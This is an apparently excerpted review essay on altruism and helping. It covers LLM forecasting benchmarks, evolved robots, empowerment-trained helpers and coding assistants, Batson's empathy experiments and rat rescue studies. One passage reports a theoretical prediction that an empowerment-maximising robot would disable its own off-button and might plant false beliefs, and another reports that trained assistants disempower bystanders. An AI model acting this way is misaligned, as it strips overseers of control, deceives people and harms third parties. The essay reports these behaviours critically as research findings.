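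Nobody can score causal forecasts about the real world, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoided this problem in their June paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and played on. In a control test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, adding a condition that changed nothing left the Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With a real change of government, the score rose to 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", but the higher score doesn't show that it responded correctly.

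In November, a larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models. The researchers replayed each saved game 1,000 times with different random events to closely estimate the true probabilities. Models read a report on the game, made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact made a clear difference, their forecasts moved in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

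No model beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used only how often the event happened in other games. Most of the models' error was there before they learned the fact, so a failure of conditional reasoning does not explain most of it. The average squared gap between the models' second forecasts and the true conditional probabilities was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's true probability before the new fact, and then ignored that fact, would have had a gap of 0.015.

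The study's causal questions used a simulated epidemic in a population of 5,000. Models read a report of how the disease had spread over 20 days, then forecast later infections, either with no vaccine or with 25, 50 or 90 per cent of people vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every vaccine question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. They evidently took the vaccine into account, but many were poor at calculating the course of an epidemic. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from standard textbook equations that used only the information in the report.

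The models also underestimated growth. When they forecast real US measles cases from 1928 to 1962 twenty weeks ahead, the true number exceeded their 75th percentile 82 per cent of the time, when it should have been at most 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings where possible, so the same models might do better at higher settings.

Success on the vaccine questions is limited evidence of causal understanding, because many texts state that vaccines reduce infections. Lee and colleagues propose withholding some of a simulator's rules, so that models would have to infer how an unfamiliar world works before predicting the effects of a change.

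## Simulated agents that evolve or learn to help

Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, but help is harder to judge because it may look the same whether or not the helper cares about the one who benefits. One approach is to study agents so simple that researchers know everything they can sense and everything that shaped their behaviour. The foraging robots that Waibel and colleagues bred are this simple.

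### Hamilton's rule and the foraging robots

Natural selection seems bound to eliminate altruism, since an animal that gives up offspring to help others leaves fewer copies of its own genes. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how altruism can survive. The relatives an animal helps are likely to carry the same genes, including any that make it helpful. According to Hamilton's rule, a helpful behaviour spreads when

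*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the expected number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the expected number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 0 for strangers and 1 for clones. Dividing by *b* gives *r* > *c*/*b*, so the behaviour spreads if relatedness exceeds the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain.

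Biologists can rarely test Hamilton's rule with exact numbers, because costs and benefits are hard to measure even in bacteria. Waibel and colleagues set both themselves in a simulation, which put eight robots and eight food items in a square arena, 50 cm across, with one white wall. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to that wall. Two of its neural network's three outputs set its wheel speeds, and the third determined whether it kept or shared the reward. It gained *c* points if it kept the reward, but if it shared, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split *b* points equally.

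The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. For *r* = 0.25, they filled each group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. On average, 1.75 of a robot's seven companions were then its clones, so a quarter of any shared reward went to copies of its own genome. For *r* = 0.75, they used seven copies of one genome and one of another. With *b* set to 1, two of the study's settings work out as follows:

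| | *r* = 0.25, *c*/*b* = 0.75 | *r* = 0.75, *c*/*b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Points the robot gains by keeping an item (*c*) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Points the other seven gain if it shares (*b*) | 1 | 1 |
| Part of those points that goes to its clones (*rb*) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *rb* − *c* | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hamilton's prediction | sharing dies out | sharing spreads |

In the first setting, sharing would help the group, because the others gain 1 point for every 0.75 the sharer gives up. The rule still predicts that sharing will die out, since most of the benefit goes to robots with different genomes.

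Waibel and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of five levels of relatedness and five cost-to-benefit ratios, each in 20 separate populations. A population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. At the start, the robots' connection weights were random, and the robots shared about half of the food they collected. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their weights, which then mutated randomly.

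Sharing rose to a high level when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell almost to zero when it was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed near one half and populations in the same treatment diverged, as expected if sharing did not affect a genome's success.

This was a fairly hard test for the rule to pass, because derivations of it usually assume that each mutation has a small effect. In the two settings above, more than 40 per cent of test mutations changed the amount of food a robot collected by over a quarter. But the researchers had also simplified the experiment by making an item worth the same whoever received it and however many other robots shared, which is often untrue in nature.

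Whether an act is altruistic also depends on the alternatives. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, classify help as cooperation instead of altruism if it also raises the helper's own fitness. They describe an earlier experiment with large tokens. Each took at least two robots to push and earned every group member a point. When the arena held only large tokens, pushing them was the only way to score, and the robots in all 20 populations learned to do it.

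The researchers then added small tokens, which one robot could push for a point of its own. Unrelated robots specialised in the small tokens, which were easier to push. Related robots pushed the large ones at their own expense, according to Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. Pushing a large token had been cooperation before the small tokens were added and was altruism afterwards, so an observer could not have distinguished the two from the push alone.

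Nothing in the networks that Waibel and colleagues evolved represents a recipient's need. The sensors can't detect how many points another robot has, and every companion gets the same share. The robots can't recognise their clones either, because all robots look alike and the network has no memory, so a robot from a population that evolved to share would keep sharing in a group of unrelated robots. Waibel and colleagues conclude that this kind of selection doesn't require "sophisticated cognitive abilities".

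### Visible and invisible partners

No robot in that experiment ever encountered another in difficulty. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated robots that did. Two robots foraged in an arena one metre square and scored a point for each food item. Sometimes a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. Alone, it took about 2,000 time steps on average to come free, but it came free five times as fast if its partner moved to within a centimetre and stayed there. The partner could not forage while it waited.

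In ten simulations, each robot always worked with a clone of itself, while in ten others, robots worked with random, unrelated partners. After 500 generations, the robots with clones for partners often helped, and the others almost never did, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

A robot that wanders around looking for food will sometimes stop next to a stuck partner by accident. To measure how often this happened, André and Nolfi took the best robot from each simulation and tested it with a stuck partner that it could see and with one that was invisible to it. They calculated a helping rate from how often and how quickly the robot freed its partner:

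| Robots that evolved with | Helping rate, partner visible | Helping rate, partner invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| Unrelated partners | 0.006 | 0.042 |

When their partner was invisible, both kinds of robot helped only by accident, at about the same low rate. When they could see the partner, the robots that had evolved with clones helped almost four times as often. Those that had evolved with unrelated partners helped about a seventh as often as they did by accident, so they were actively avoiding the stuck robot. Collisions are harmful because a robot has trouble getting away from an immobile object.

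The control shows that seeing the partner caused the help, which Waibel and colleagues could not establish with the robots they bred. It doesn't show that the network represented the partner's difficulty. André and Nolfi made stuck robots turn blue so that the robots would not also have to evolve a way of signalling for help. Because only stuck robots were blue, a network that approached anything blue would have scored just as well. An experimenter could test for this by turning a freely moving partner blue and leaving a stuck one green. A robot that approached the first but not the second would be responding to colour rather than difficulty, a mistake like that of a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick.

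André and Nolfi also tried to evolve reciprocity, in which robots help partners that have helped them. They gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded how often the partner had helped, and ran ten simulations for 2,000 generations. The robots hardly helped, and what help they gave didn't depend on the partner's record.

The network was capable of reciprocity, since an efficient reciprocator evolved when the researchers rewarded robots directly for helping only helpful partners. When they then added about one such reciprocator per generation to ordinary populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations. But turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 separate mutations, and robots with only some of them did badly. Some were so strongly attracted to their partners that they didn't forage, and others collided with their partners and couldn't get away.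 Selection may therefore never produce a helpful disposition, even if the network is capable of it and it would be advantageous once common.

### A reward for another agent's options

Reinforcement learning replaces generations of selection with trial and error by a single agent. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. A programmer could train an agent to help by rewarding it whenever another agent succeeds, but this requires knowing what the other agent is trying to do.

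Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid this requirement by rewarding the helper for the number of options open to the other agent, which they call the leader. They rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that under certain symmetry conditions, an action that keeps more future states within reach is better for most possible goals than one that keeps fewer. A helper that gives the leader more options will therefore usually help the leader, whatever it wants.

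Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the leader's options in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after *n* steps.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is. It is the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each state, and it is highest when many states are about equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move alone, which is much easier to calculate.

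Suppose the leader stands in the middle of a row of five cells, with a door between cells 3 and 4. At each step it picks at random among the moves open to it: left, right or staying put. Looking two steps ahead, the measures are:

| | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Cells the leader could be in | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Discrete choice | 3 | 5 |
| Entropic choice (bits) | 1.48 | 2.20 |
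| Immediate choice (bits) | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Opening the door raises all three, whether or not the leader's goal is in cell 5. But if the leader starts in cell 1, it can reach only cells 1 to 3 in two steps, whether the door is open or closed. A helper that looks only two steps ahead then gets no immediate reward for opening the door.

The first experiments used slightly larger grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers learned to stand there only if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to future reward. In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. But a helper with a short horizon and a high weight on future reward stood in the entrance and blocked the leader. A dead end offers few moves, so by the helper's measure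 the leader was better off outside the corridor, away from the apple.

An earlier method by Du and colleagues had the same difficulty. Its helper opened the door when it looked two to five steps ahead and left the corridor clear when it looked one or two steps ahead, so only a horizon of two steps worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their own helpers succeeded in both grids with a long horizon and a high weight on the future. But they identified the right settings by checking whether the leader got its apple, which a designer who didn't know the leader's goal couldn't do.

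In larger environments, the researchers used immediate choice. One was a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The helper received no reward for apples, yet the leader collected about as many as when the researchers rewarded the helper for them. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield a leader from pursuers, and did so better than helpers that lost points for each capture. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's options change at every step, whereas captures are rare and so give little feedback.

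A test without movement gave a similar result. At each step, the helper had one unit of each of three resources to divide between two consumers, each of which used only two of the three. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 per cent of the time when the helper distributed the resources at random, compared with 7 to 8 per cent with helpers trained on the consumers' options and 8 per cent with a helper trained on their actual preferences.

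These results are good evidence that options can stand in for goals in simple settings. In the foraging and tag games, however, the researchers calculated the reward from the leader's own trained network instead of making the helper estimate it from watching the leader. That network had already learned to seek apples or avoid capture, so the reward gave the helpers indirect information about the leader's goal. Immediate choice is also low whenever a leader has one clearly best move, so the measure can't distinguish a leader that is pursuing a clear goal from one that has no other move available.

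### Language models trained to empower their users

Researchers usually call this kind of objective "empowerment", after a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. An agent's empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry about what happens later. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. In the row of five cells, an open door raises the leader's two-step empowerment from log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

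*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models that suggest code as someone programs. Such assistants often guess too much, so the programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to repair the part based on a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

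Their method, Empower, needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable each following token is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation for which

probability of the whole continuation > 2^(−η)

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.54. The assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

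Uncertainty about a person's next token limits their empowerment, because the token can't provide more information about the rest of the program than there is uncertainty about the token itself. A predictable token therefore gives the person little influence, and the assistant might as well write it. But a token can be hard to predict without giving the person much influence. The name of a temporary variable, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. The method is therefore better at identifying places where the programmer has little influence than places where the programmer has much.

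Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with another language model, Google's Gemma 3, as the programmer. On 554 competition problems, the success rate with Empower was on average 192 per cent higher than with assistants trained on continuations of other lengths. Gemma had also written the training programs, which might have favoured any assistant trained on them, but the comparison assistants were trained on the same programs, and Empower also led when a Llama model acted as the programmer.

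They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. For the trained assistant, η was 4 this time, which allowed any continuation with a probability above 1/16. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |
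| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. They accepted a higher share of its suggestions but fewer in total (about 17 compared with 21, by these averages). The study doesn't show that stopping at decisions caused this preference, because an assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions might have been just as popular.

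A preference for an assistant also doesn't show that it left people more able to do things. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a version of noughts and crosses for the web. Some used an agent that edited the code for them, and others used a chatbot that explained syntax while they wrote the code themselves. People preferred the agent, and it improved results on the first task. But its users understood their code less well, and were no more successful when they later had to extend it without the agent.

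*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, likewise found that users sometimes gave good ratings to exchanges that could disempower them. It recommends that developers build empowerment into the models that score an assistant's replies during training. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants can guide a student towards an answer without stating it.

### Options that nobody wants

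In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that a short horizon does not fully explain why the helper blocked the corridor. In their example, a person has three steps to reach one of four goals, and a robot can offer one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person could want, and it blocks the way to all four goals. The second lets the person reach any goal but freezes the switches.

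With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the working interface, the person can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore offers the useless switches, and adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

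The proof shows what can happen but not how often it does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was something the person might want. Empowerment and a measure based on attaining goals ranked these situations fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement). This is a favourable case, because in real environments most of what a person could change is of no interest to anyone.

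Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that counts goals instead of states. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they calculate the probability *C* that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can be certain of reaching either of two goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with an even chance of reaching any of four has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so the measure favours reliable options over numerous ones. In the example with the switches, the working interface gives the person 2 bits and the switches count for nothing.

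*C* depends on how people actually behave, so it also accounts for their mistakes. A longer menu offers more goals, but people are more likely to pick the wrong item, so each goal is less likely to be reached. In one of the paper's models, the best length is six items, and a person picks the intended one about 60 per cent of the time. If people make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay takes only 1 per cent off the value of reaching a goal, the robot should ask for confirmation once before it obeys.

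Heitzig and Potham have so far worked this out only in theory, and some of the behaviour they predict is unattractive. They expect such a robot to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped more of them reach their goals.

Their full objective adds up power across people in a way that protects those who have least. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained assistants that could move boxes out of the way to empower one simulated user on a small grid, which a bystander also used. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

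Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box in place because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did more harm, especially when they could also freeze the bystander. With that ability, they disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for the assistants that maximised empowerment.

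Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and somebody still had to decide how much weight to give each person.

### Whether either kind of agent helps for another's sake

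Sharing spread among the robots only when enough of the benefit went to relatives, because selection acted on the points that went to copies of a genome. Reward training strengthens any behaviour that raises an estimate of how freely another agent can act, whether or not the agents are related.

The robots are better examples of altruistic behaviour than the helper in the apple game or the coding assistant. A robot that shared gave up points it could have kept, and a robot that stopped to free its partner lost foraging time. The helper in the apple game received no reward for apples, so it had none to lose, and the coding assistant gives up nothing when it stops writing. Help from these two is prosocial but not altruistic under the definitions used here, although Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose definition does not require the helper to give anything up, call it altruistic.

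At first sight, the trained helper in the grid experiments seems closer to having an altruistic motive. It gets no food or favours in return, so its help isn't a means to a selfish end. The network that Waibel and colleagues bred contains no information about how the other robots fare, but the trained helper learned a table of values that estimate the leader's future options after each possible move. In a limited sense, it represents something about the leader and acts to increase it.

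But the helper increases an estimate of the leader's options, which is not the same as the leader's good. When the leader headed for an apple in a dead end, the helper stood in its way. Someone who cared about the leader would have stepped aside, because they would value its options mainly for helping it get what it wants. A longer horizon fixed the behaviour by bringing the estimate back into line with the leader's interests, but it gave the helper no information about those interests.

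One could reply that freedom is part of a person's good, and that a helper which promotes it without judging anyone's goals shows a kind of respect. This is a fair defence of the objective as a design for assistants, since the objective leaves people to decide what they want. But it doesn't fit the corridor case, where the helper kept the leader from going where the leader was trying to go.

There is even less reason to attribute a motive to the coding assistant. Each of its training examples was a stretch of predictable text that ended where the next part became hard to predict. To reproduce that pattern, the assistant has to be good at predicting what usually comes next in a program. It doesn't need to represent the programmer's options, because the researchers had already used the idea of those options to choose where each example should end.

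## Helping by people and rats, and how motives are tested

Nobody can list everything a person or a rat senses, as Waibel and colleagues could for their robots, so psychologists change the circumstances of a helpful act and see whether the help continues. They developed this method to test the old claim that people help others only for their own benefit.

### Psychological egoism

Psychological egoism holds that self-interest ultimately motivates everything people do. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning office building. Although it seems odd to suggest that she did this to benefit herself, an egoist can answer that she wanted to be a hero or dreaded the guilt of leaving him there, perhaps without being aware of it. An egoist can explain any helpful act this way, so no single act, however great the sacrifice, refutes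 the theory.

If the egoist means only that Pam did what she wanted, the claim is true of everything anyone does on purpose, and it leaves open whether she wanted something for herself or for Jim. Feeling good afterwards doesn't show that she acted for herself either. She may have been happy because Jim was alive, which makes sense only if she already wanted him to live.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street will want to go there. That desire is instrumental and would disappear if they learned the café had closed. An ultimate desire doesn't depend on a belief that satisfying it will bring something else. Egoists think all ultimate desires are self-interested, while defenders of altruism think some are for another person's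 well-being.

This distinction makes the egoist's redescriptions testable. If Pam wants to help Jim only as a means to something else, she should lose interest in helping once she can get that thing more easily some other way.

### Batson's escape experiment

Watching someone suffer is distressing, and helping them can end that distress. In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people help only to get this relief. The participants, 44 women studying psychology, believed they were watching another student, Elaine, over closed-circuit television as she did a task and received electric shocks at random intervals. They were actually watching a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

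The researchers varied how easily participants could escape. They told some that they would have to watch eight more trials if they declined, and told the others that they could leave. They also varied empathy, by which Batson means feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need, rather than feeling upset or alarmed oneself. People tend to feel more for those who resemble them, so the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very similar to the participant's own or very different.

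Suppose that taking the shocks would cost a participant 5 units of discomfort, watching eight more trials would cost 7, and leaving would cost nothing. If she cares only about her own comfort, she will take Elaine's place when she would otherwise have to watch, since 5 is less than 7, but she will walk out when she is free to go. If she wants Elaine's suffering to end, walking out achieves nothing, because the shocks will continue. These are the shares of participants who agreed to take the shocks:

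| | Leaving easy | Leaving difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Among people with low empathy, an easy exit cut helping by 46 percentage points, as expected if people help to relieve their own distress. Among those with high empathy, it made no real difference. The rates were 91 and 82 per cent, a gap of one person, since each group had only 11 members. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic, with consistent results.

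The pattern did not hold in a 1983 experiment in which Batson and colleagues described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". Even participants who reported a good deal of empathy helped less when they could easily leave. This result is compatible with altruism, since a stronger wish to avoid pain can override a real wish to help. A refusal to help therefore counts against the altruistic explanation only if the experimenter knows how strong the competing wish was.

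The design also has a gap. If thinking about Elaine at home would cause a participant 6 units of distress, even a purely selfish one would take the shocks in both conditions. Stocks and colleagues addressed this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of mind. Participants who felt empathy helped more, even when they expected to forget the victim fairly easily.

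### Guilt, mood and reputation

Relief is only one of the things a selfish helper might want. Batson and colleagues went on to test others, each with its own experiment:

- **Guilt.** In 1988, they told some participants that most of the people asked before them had refused, which gave them an excuse. The excuse reduced helping among people with low empathy but made little difference among people with high empathy.
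- **Credit for helping.** In another 1988 experiment, participants expected to do a task that would spare someone shocks, and some then learned that the person was already safe. Those who felt empathy were in a better mood whenever the person escaped, even if they had done nothing themselves.
- **Sadness.** In 1989, participants learned that something else would soon lift their mood whether or not they helped. Those with high empathy still helped more.

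Concern for reputation has been harder to rule out as a motive. In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, either objectively or while imagining how she felt. The researchers then invited the students to spend time with her. In the secret condition, the students replied in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Those who had imagined her feelings offered more time, whether or not others would know their answer.

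That study had only 32 participants, and a companion study had 22. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026), in *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing*, report that McCauley and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in 2024. They ran a new test in which 100 Japanese students each divided ¥500 with a stranger, who was in fact fictitious. They told some students that the stranger had just lost ¥400 of a ¥500 fee in a lottery. They also varied whether the stranger would learn how much the student gave, along with the student's room number. The average gifts were:

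| | Stranger lost nothing | Stranger lost ¥400 |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger learns of the gift | ¥192 | ¥318 |
| Stranger doesn't learn of it | ¥229 | ¥210 |

Hearing about the stranger's loss raised students' gifts by ¥127 when the stranger would find out and had no significant effect otherwise. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that generosity towards the unlucky depends on reputation. The result counts against the idea that need alone moves people to give, but it is weak evidence about empathy. Students who heard about the loss reported no more concern for the stranger than those who didn't (3.66 and 3.77 on a seven-point scale), so the experiment may not have produced the feeling it was meant to test. Some students may have followed a norm of equal shares, since a gift of ¥450 would have left both parties equally well off after the loss, counting the student's own ¥500 fee.

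Even perfect secrecy doesn't rule out fear of punishment as a motive for helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe an all-knowing God punishes those who refuse to help, and a sealed envelope would hide nothing from such a God.

### A sense of oneness

In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* to testing selfish motives one at a time. If one experiment rules out guilt and another rules out sadness, sadness could still explain the helping in the first and guilt the helping in the second. They proposed testing several selfish motives at once, and added a new one. People may help those close to them because they see part of themselves in the other person, in which case they are partly helping themselves.

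In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, then imagined that this person had just lost their home. They chose among seven levels of help, starting with none. The researchers measured oneness by asking which pair of overlapping circles best represented the relationship and how well the word "we" described it. In all three of the paper's studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis accounted for oneness.

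The objection to testing one motive at a time is sound, but it is doubtful that oneness is a selfish motive. A woman who saves for her own old age is not being altruistic, because she will benefit, but a woman who picks two heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister still knows which of them has lost her home. Cialdini and colleagues accept this, saying that identities merge only conceptually, but then the circles may measure little more than closeness. They also argue that helping someone who shares one's genes can be selfish, which conflates the biological and psychological senses of altruism that Sober distinguished. In two further experiments, designed to avoid methodological problems in these studies, Batson and colleagues again found that empathy contributed to helping.

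The experiments are good evidence that relief from distress does not explain all human helping. The evidence against reputation as a full explanation is weaker, and nobody has tested every selfish motive together.

### Rats that free their cagemates

Rats can't report their feelings, so experiments on them depend entirely on behaviour. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a tube, once a day for 12 days. The free rat could release the cagemate by tipping over a door. Nobody trained it to do this, but the experimenter opened the door halfway if the rat had not opened it after a set time.

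Of 30 rats, 23 became regular openers, typically after about a week. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat. At first the rats froze when the door fell. Later they opened it soon after the session began, always with their heads, and no longer froze, which suggests that they expected the result.

Another group of rats were given two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast. The free rat could have eaten all the chocolate before releasing its cagemate, but on average it ate 3.5 chips and the cagemate ate the rest. Rats given an empty tube instead of a trapped cagemate ate 4.8. Rats that freed a cagemate therefore ate about 1.3 fewer chips, so freeing it counts as altruistic behaviour, whatever the motive.

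Rats might free a trapped cagemate because they want company. To test this, the researchers changed the tube so that the trapped rat could leave only into a separate arena. Over about four weeks of testing, nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate they couldn't meet, but gradually stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, noticed that these nine rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. When inexperienced rats started with the version in which the other rat escaped to a distant chamber, they didn't keep opening the door. Habit could therefore explain part of the original result. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* supports this suspicion with the finding that rats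 used to freeing a companion continued to open the tube when it was empty.

Researchers then replaced the tube with water. Rats opened a door for a soaked rat in a pool, but not for a rat in the same pool when the pool was dry, according to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*. Company was available both times, so it can't explain the difference. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues replied with experiments in which rats also preferred to release a wet rat, but did so for its company and because they liked being near the pool. A later design addressed the point about company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes a three-chamber apparatus in which rats released a soaked rat into a chamber they couldn't enter.

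Wanting company is therefore probably one of several motives. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Animal empathy reconsidered*. They rate rats fairly high for flexible behaviour but give them only 0.4 for taking another's perspective, compared with 4 for people.

### Whose distress the rats are ending

Ruling out a desire for company would not establish that the rats' motive is altruistic. *Anxiolytic Treatment* also reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube for chocolate but failed to free a trapped cagemate. The study presents this as evidence that distress, not company, drives the helping. The result does support that conclusion, but a rat that helped only to calm itself would behave the same way, because the drug would already have calmed it.

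Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concede the point, concluding that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Their free rats could not leave the arena, so they were all in the same position as Batson's participants who had to keep watching. A rat version of his experiment would add a side chamber where the free rat could escape the sight, sound and smell of the trapped one.

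In preliminary tests, Kalamari and colleagues used a cylinder so small that the trapped rats struggled and showed clear physical signs of distress. The free rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever that would have opened it. An animal that wanted to end its own discomfort would behave this way, but fear might also have overwhelmed a wish to help.

It is even uncertain how much the usual tube distresses a rat. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked rats in a tube during four sessions and left it open in a fifth, when the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats that had been locked in for ten minutes learned to press a lever to get back in. Rats burrow, so they may like tubes, but they could still dislike being locked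 in one. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded more alarm calls when a rat was trapped than when the tube was empty.

### Whether concern must be felt

Batson's experiments show that empathy often leads people to help, but not that the motive to help is the feeling itself or that only empathy could produce it.

*Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (Currie, 2026) is mainly about whether people can empathise with a chatbot, but its argument also bears on whether a chatbot could care about people. On the accounts of empathy Currie draws on, emotions evaluate another's situation as good or bad and drive the helper to act. Without them, as the primatologist Frans de Waal puts it, we would be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, forever puzzled by what others feel. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no emotions and therefore can't truthfully report that it acted out of concern.

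The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a stronger claim in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She argues that a moral zombie, which behaves like a moral person but feels nothing, couldn't understand what it means to inflict pain, because that takes experience of pain. Its "values" would be weighted items on a list. It couldn't really value anything, so it couldn't act for moral reasons.

The opposing view is that treating another's interests as reasons in their own right is enough for altruism. The usual definition of an altruistic motive fits this view, since it doesn't mention feeling. Newen and colleagues give the example of an anaesthetist who sees that a patient is frightened and calms the patient without sharing the fear.

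A person who helps from duty is a useful test of both views. Suppose a man feels nothing for his elderly neighbour but does her shopping every Friday because he thinks he ought to. If concern has to be felt, he has none, but Kant would have admired him because he thought that conduct has true moral worth only when it comes from duty rather than inclination.

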